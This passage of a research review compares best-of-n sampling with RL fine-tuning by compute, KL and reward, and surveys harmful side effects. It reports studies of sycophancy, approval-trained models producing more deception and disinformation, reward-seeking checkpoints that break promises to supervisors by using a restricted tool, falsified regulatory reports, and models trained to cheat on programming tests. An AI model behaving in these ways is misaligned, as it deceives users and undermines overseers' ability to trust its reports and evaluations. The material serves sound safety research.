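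In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code that draws a described picture. They compared best-of-N scores after 30 training steps with scores at later checkpoints, up to step 900. The straight lines they fitted to the differences reached zero at between 1 million and 100 million samples. They concluded that matching the benefit of training would take about a million samples.

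But both checkpoints get N samples in this comparison, so the number needed to match one sample from the later checkpoint is smaller. The crossings are also extrapolations, and the earlier checkpoint had already had some training. The score was the training reward, which measures similarity between text and image. The result suggests that training can raise this proxy far more than a practical number of samples can, but it doesn't show that the pictures improved as much.

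Later work casts doubt on how general the crossings in mathematics are. Estimates of pass@k at neighboring values of k reuse the same responses, so error bars drawn separately at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang (2026) tested whole curves at once in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. Of nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one met the standard for a crossing, and it no longer did after a correction for multiple tests.

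The results depended heavily on the limit on response length. One 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no crossing with its base at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 31% of its responses and the trained model in 12%, so equal numbers of samples did not give the two models equal chances to finish.

With 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts per problem. Two 7-billion-parameter models did not fall measurably behind in up to 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, all four models that Yang trained with GRPO fell behind at about 200 attempts.

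The losses came from a few problems. A base model had solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts, but the trained model solved one 105 times and the other never. Across the models tested, training left the model repeating one wrong answer on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise attributes the reversal to the loss of problems that the base model could sometimes solve. Others think that longer training avoids the reversal, according to the summary of the debate in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026).

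### Steps, rollouts and hours

The unit of compute matters even when both methods are forms of training. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it learns nothing when they are all right or all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates responses to extra prompts until it has a full batch of useful ones. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes POPO, which instead fills the rest of the batch with useful groups of responses from recent steps.

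They compared the three methods on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and on geometry problems with diagrams. A rollout is one response generated during training:

| Task and method | Accuracy | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, GRPO | 51.6% | 205,000 | 2.8 |
| Countdown, POPO | 60.4% | 205,000 | 3.2 |
| Countdown, DAPO | 61.5% | 877,000 | 5.6 |
| Geometry, GRPO | 44.9% | 492,000 | 6.8 |
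| Geometry, POPO | 50.0% | 492,000 | 6.8 |
| Geometry, DAPO | 50.6% | 1,438,000 | 11.2 |

On Countdown, DAPO used more than four times as many rollouts as POPO, although the two look about equally efficient when plotted against training steps. With POPO's budget of 205,000 rollouts, DAPO would have completed less than a quarter of its run.

Counting rollouts overstates the difference in running time, because both methods also spend time on updates. On Countdown, DAPO generated 672,000 more rollouts than POPO and took about 2.4 hours longer. At that rate, generating responses would account for only about a quarter of POPO's running time. A method that reduces rollouts may therefore reduce compute by a much smaller proportion.

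### What equal compute means for safety

Equal compute does not imply similar optimization pressure. Two PPO runs of the same length, one with a strong KL penalty and one without, use almost the same compute but can end at very different KL and proxy reward. For best-of-n, the pressure that a given amount of compute allows depends on the number of prompts.

The *AlpacaFarm* figures show how much. Training to PPO's peak cost as much as 160,000 ordinary responses. Spread over M prompts, the same compute allows n = 1 + 160,000/M:

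| Prompts answered | n at equal compute | KL of best-of-n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 161 | 4.09 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 1.89 |
| 40,000 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 160,000 | 2 | 0.19 |

The PPO policy is the same in every row, but its comparison with best-of-n changes with the expected number of prompts. At 1,000 prompts, best-of-n uses n = 161, far above the best n of about 16, so it looks prone to overoptimization. At 160,000 prompts, it uses n = 2 and hardly optimizes, so it has little chance to exploit the reward model but also gives little improvement.

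Developers don't have to use the whole compute budget, though. With 1,000 prompts, they could use best-of-16 and save 90% of the compute. It makes more sense to treat compute as a ceiling and compare each method at its best setting below that ceiling. But finding that setting requires a measure of true quality, because the proxy reward is highest at the largest n.

A cap on n limits overoptimization even when the developer has no such measure. With n at most 16, the KL cannot exceed 1.84 nats, and no response becomes more than 16 times as likely, however wrong the reward model is. Wahi points out that the limit holds only while the cap stays fixed, because log n grows slowly but without bound.

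The compute required discourages developers from raising the cap on n, since doubling n doubles the compute for every answer and adds at most 0.7 nats of KL. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized PPO runs, by contrast, doubling the length of training roughly quadrupled the KL. (Longer training may also teach a model to seek reward, which the next section discusses.) After training, an overoptimized policy uses no more compute per response than a good one, unless its answers are longer.

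### Choosing n from logged data

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate how well best-of-n would do at each n from a log that has one response per prompt and records whether each response was good. The method works for a company that can sample from the model but cannot see its probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues' earlier method for tuning n needs the true reward of every sampled response.

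The new method weights each logged outcome by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. To estimate u, the company draws fresh responses to the same prompt and calculates the fraction that the reward model scores lower. For n = 16, a response that scores higher than 90% of the fresh ones has a weight of 3.3, and a median response has a weight of 0.0005. The same fresh responses can be used for every n.

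To reduce noise, Schweisthal and colleagues add a model that predicts outcomes and use the weighted log to correct its errors. The estimate stays unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with n = 256, the predictions alone were off by 0.369 on average and the corrected estimate by 0.003.

Estimates become less precise as n grows, because a few high-ranking responses carry most of the weight. The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), the same as best-of-n's coverage coefficient. With weighting alone, 1,000 logged outcomes are therefore about as informative as roughly 120 unweighted outcomes at n = 16 and 8 at n = 256. In the simulation, the corrected estimate's 95% interval was about nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

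The simplest way to use the estimates is to pick the n with the highest estimated quality. A more cautious rule is to calculate a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single sample, adjusted for the number of values of n tried, and pick the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With a large enough log and 95% bounds, the chosen n is worse than a single sample at most 5% of the time.

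Tests of both rules used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. With a weak reward model, the score of the selected response kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For the strongest of the three models, always using n = 256 often gave worse answers than a single sample. Both rules did much better, and the cautious one made fewer harmful choices. The guarantee covers only the outcome recorded in the log, so if that outcome is user approval, the rule can still pick an n that produces more answers that are popular but wrong.

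*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct responses and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed and vary more among incorrect responses, best-of-n can select an incorrect response at large n even when incorrect responses score lower on average.

For example, suppose half the responses are correct. Their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect responses' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 64% of the responses that score above 2 are correct, but only 7% of those that score above 5 are. The paper uses this analysis to derive a criterion that estimates the risk of oversampling using only reward scores. The theory describes very large n, and the paper leaves open how to tell from real data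 whether a practical n is large enough.

Reweighting a log works much less well for a trained policy than for best-of-n. A developer can't compute the policy's density ratios from ranks, and instead needs the probabilities that the policy and the model that produced the log each assign to every response. Even then, the weights can be far more uneven than those of best-of-n at the same KL. A developer can therefore often choose n from old data, but usually needs new outcomes from the trained policy to decide when to stop training.

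## Studies of harmful behaviour and side effects

Gold reward is a single score for overall answer quality, so it can rise while a particular harmful behaviour becomes more common. Some experiments measure such behaviours directly, but few were designed to compare optimization methods. They plot harm against different quantities, such as the number of samples, the approval gained and the length of a training run.

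### Sycophancy under selection and training

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured three forms in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Feedback sycophancy means praising an argument more when the user claims to like it. Answer sycophancy means shifting the answer to a factual question toward the user's guess. Mimicry sycophancy means repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

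They tracked all three under best-of-n and under reinforcement learning, using the reward model Anthropic built to train Claude 2. For best-of-n, they drew 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. For reinforcement learning, they tested Claude 2 at successive points in its training.

Mimicry and answer sycophancy fell as n increased in best-of-n sampling, while mimicry and feedback sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning. The best-of-n results are measured against n and the reinforcement learning results against training progress, so on their own they don't show whether best-of-n is the safer way to use this reward model.

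The horizontal axis does not match the two methods on KL. Best-of-32 has a KL of at most 2.5 nats, while the reinforcement learning curve is plotted against training progress, which has no fixed relation to KL. The experiment could give these results if mimicry falls at low KL and rises at high KL under both methods. The starting models also differed, so the same reward model was applied to different initial behaviour.

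The prompts also differed. Best-of-n applied the reward model to the test prompts themselves. During Claude 2's training, the reward model scored responses to a separate mix of prompts, so the sycophancy tests measured how the trained behaviour generalized. Even if a reward model scored the right poet higher on every poetry prompt, training on its scores for other prompts could make the trained model generally agreeable and lead it to name the wrong poet. That would be a disadvantage of training, but this experiment can't separate it from the other differences.

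A fair test would start both methods from the same model and record average reward on the poetry prompts at each n and each checkpoint. Researchers could then compare mimicry at equal reward, and again at equal KL on those prompts. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between reward model and optimization method to future work.

They did hold n fixed when comparing reward models. They prompted the helpful-only Claude to agree with users' misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses to each. For the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model chose a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An ideal selector, which always chooses a truthful response if there is one, still did so about 25% of the time. Both selectors had the same samples and the same upper limit on KL, 7.3 nats, so the about 50-point difference comes from the reward model's errors.

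"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" found that Claude 2's reward model preferred sycophantic responses to short human-written corrections 95% of the time. The two sets of responses were unequally optimized, because each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 according to the helpful-only Claude's reward model, while the corrections were not selected this way. The 95% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the reward model prefers typical sycophantic answers to typical truthful ones. When the truthful answer also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, although it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

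### Longer answers at the same win rate

Gui and colleagues, who proved that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate at a given KL, also measured how much each method causes unintended changes in the answers. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two tasks, helpful dialogue and Reddit summaries. A public reward model both labeled the training pairs and judged the win rates, so the proxy and gold rewards were the same. Any unwanted change in the answers was therefore a side effect, not the result of a gap between the two rewards.

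The comparison included best-of-n, DPO and IPO at several values of β, and BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate best-of-n. It combines ordinary fine-tuning on the best of n responses with an IPO loss on the best and worst. The theory of best-of-n determines the target of the IPO loss, so that loss needs no search over β.

DPO and IPO nearly doubled average response length at win rates comparable to BoNBoN's, while best-of-n and BoNBoN changed it little. When one prompt asked for a list of dirty words, BoNBoN's model declined in one short sentence. A model trained with IPO, with a similar win rate of about 85%, took three sentences and added that no one understands why some words are offensive.

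The estimated KL did not reflect these differences in length. Answers can become much longer with only a small increase in KL. Suppose the base policy ends its answer after each sentence with probability 1/4, so that answers average four sentences. If training lowers this probability to 1/8 and changes nothing else, answers average eight sentences. Each decision to stop or continue then contributes 0.048 nats, and an average answer contains eight of them, so the total is 0.39 nats, less than a third of the KL of best-of-8. A developer who matched two methods on KL could easily miss that one had doubled the length of its answers.

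Gui and colleagues' main comparison holds win rate equal, which is close to matching on achieved reward. BoNBoN also had the advantage at equal KL, with a higher win rate. More samples don't explain BoNBoN's advantage, since DPO and IPO still did worse when trained on the same best and worst of eight responses. The experiment included no online reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether PPO would have lengthened the answers as much.

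The lengthening probably comes from the offline losses, which can shift probability to responses outside the preference pairs. Gui and colleagues found that with IPO, this probability tended to go to very long responses. The fine-tuning part of BoNBoN prevents this by keeping the best responses likely.

### Forgetting and KL

Training can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, programming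 and following instructions.

At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than supervised training. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed during reinforcement learning but fell a lot during supervised training, most of all in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task on which they could train a network to convergence. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a 4. They measured how much training on this task harmed the network's ability to recognize clothing.

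When a task has many correct answers, policies that solve it perfectly can have very different KL from the base network. Suppose the task is to output an even digit, and the base network spreads its answers evenly over the ten digits. A policy that spreads its answers evenly over the even digits has a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Always answering "4" is just as accurate but has a KL of log 10, or 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of correct answers that the network already gives, which leads toward the lower-KL solution. Supervised training moves the network toward whichever solution its labels show, even if that solution has a high KL.

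Forgetting followed the same curve against KL for both methods, and a quadratic in KL explained 96% of its variation. This KL was measured from the base policy to the trained one. KL in the opposite direction, which is the usual choice in overoptimization studies, explained 93%, and changes in the weights explained between 34% and 58%.

The safety conclusion therefore depends on the matching axis. Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training at equal accuracy, but about the same amount at equal KL. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this by choosing the labels that give perfect accuracy at the lowest possible KL. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The study did not match the methods on compute.

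The evidence for language models is weaker, since KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to measurement noise because the errors of the fit average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it does not rule out a systematic difference between the methods at equal KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also say the relationship is untested in the largest models.

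A further experiment on the chemistry questions separated two features of reinforcement learning: training on the model's own responses and lowering the probability of wrong ones. A method that only fine-tuned the model on its own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised training. So the low KL came from training on the model's own responses.

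This result is compatible with the high KL of PPO in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because training on a model's own responses can use less KL than imitating outside answers but still much more than best-of-n. Low forgetting also doesn't rule out harmful behaviour, because a model can keep its general knowledge while becoming more deceptive.

### Deception and audience approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience and then counted harmful messages. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each item, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them.

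Rejection fine-tuning trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback did the same and also trained the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. Both methods used 1,024 items per task and one pass through the data. GPT-4o then checked each model's messages about 1,024 new items.

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different runs. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning. The audience preferred its pitches to the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points in sales. This is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024.

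The election figures also come from different runs. The 4.9-point gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback, which gained 7.5 points. The share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and encouragement of unsafe behavior rose from 1.60% to 1.86%.

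Dividing each rise in harm by the gain in approval puts the two training methods on a common scale. In each cell below, rejection fine-tuning comes first and text feedback second:

| Harm and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Rise in harm (points) | Rise per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales misrepresentation, Llama | 6.26 / 5.93 | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.02 / 0.05 |
| Election disinformation, Qwen | 2.41 / 3.04 | 1.27 / 1.53 | 0.53 / 0.50 |
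| Election disinformation, Llama | 4.16 / 4.87 | 1.33 / 1.33 | 0.32 / 0.27 |
| Social media disinformation, Qwen | 5.44 / 7.51 | 2.31 / 3.13 | 0.42 / 0.42 |
| Social media disinformation, Llama | 2.82 / 2.43 | −1.14 / −2.25 | −0.40 / −0.93 |

After the same number of items, Qwen produced more social media disinformation with text feedback than with rejection fine-tuning. Per point of approval, the two methods were equal on this task, and text feedback was slightly better on election disinformation. Text feedback looks clearly worse only on Llama's sales pitches, where the difference is about two messages in 1,024.

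El and Zou's broader conclusion is that training for approval tends to increase harm. This doesn't depend on how the two methods are matched, because it rests on comparing each trained model with its untrained version. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, and the exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. Approval rose among human participants as well as simulated people, with the human participants preferring the pitches of Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons.

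Rejection fine-tuning on two messages is meant to imitate best-of-2, so its harm can be compared with what selection alone could cause. Best-of-2 can at most double the probability of any kind of message. It could therefore raise Qwen's rate of social media disinformation from 1.66% to at most 3.32%, but the trained model reached 3.97%. If the difference is real, training added harm that selection alone could not have caused. The difference is only about seven posts in 1,024, however, so it may be due to chance.

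### Traits that spread along with reward

El and Zou did not reward deception itself, but a harmful trait can spread without being rewarded directly if responses that have it tend to receive higher rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation divides the change in a trait's average into selection, in which responses with the trait become more or less common, and transmission, in which the trait changes within a given response.

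If an optimization method only reweights the base policy's responses, transmission is zero, and

change in the trait's average = covariance of the trait with π/π₀ under the base policy

Best-of-2 sampling multiplies a response's probability by twice the fraction of the base policy's responses that it beats on reward. If 2% of the base policy's messages are deceptive and they beat 70% of its messages on average, best-of-2 makes them 1.4 times as common, or 2.8% of messages. The harm therefore depends on how a method weights high-reward responses as well as on the reward model.

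*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also tests the equation during training, on GSM8K with GRPO. The traits were features of the model's internal activity, produced by a part of the network that stayed fixed. A given response therefore always had the same features, and only selection among responses could make a feature more or less common. Over 20 training steps, the equation accurately accounted for the changes in these features, and a feature's initial correlation with reward indicated the direction of its change.

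The features leveled off early, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. If harmful traits behave the same way, the harm per point of reward would be high early in a run and lower later. Each ratio in the table above comes from a single trained model, so it may not hold for a longer or shorter run.

### Reward-seeking over a training run

A model can also learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores it) rewards, and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

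To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that the grader favors a certain behavior while users or developers oppose it, and the second copy's said the reverse. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as the rate of the behavior in the first copy minus its rate in the second. A model that ignores what either side wants has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points.

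They applied this test to several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in coding style over those of users or developers. The gap between two parties' preferences changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader.

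In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance does not explain the difference. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it was not simply more dishonest. A developer who tested both checkpoints only under that belief would have judged the late one safer.

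The axis here is progress through a single run. Samples and compute can only increase during a run, so the trend would still be upward if plotted against either. It would also be upward against KL or proxy reward if these rose from one checkpoint to the next, although its shape could change. If KL grew with the square of the number of steps, as in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized PPO runs, a steady rise over steps would flatten when plotted against KL. But a single run cannot show whether another method would produce less reward-seeking at the same KL or the same reward.

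Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so it cannot make the model more reward-seeking over time. But it can return reward-seeking responses up to n times as often as the base policy does. A trained model can carry reward-seeking behaviour into situations that no reward model scores.

Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. In one coding-style test, the grader gap of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. The gap rose far less for a second model, Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

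#### Varied training at equal compute

The mix of tasks may matter as much as the length of training. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training at fixed compute favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

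A simplified calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times less likely than the ordinary way of solving each task, and every rewarded update doubles the weight of the strategies that succeed. After 20 updates on one task, both weights have doubled 20 times, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times less likely. If the same 20 updates are spread evenly over ten tasks, the weight of each task's ordinary solution doubles only twice, but the weight of reward-seeking doubles 20 times because it works on every task. Reward-seeking ends up about 260 times more likely than the ordinary solution.

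Both runs in this example use the same number of updates, but reward-seeking almost disappears in one and almost completely replaces other behaviour in the other. Matching on compute or samples would not account for this difference unless the two methods also trained on the same tasks. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as the ordinary solutions and that what a model learns about it on one task transfers fully to the others. With weaker transfer, reward-seeking would need more tasks or more updates to become dominant.
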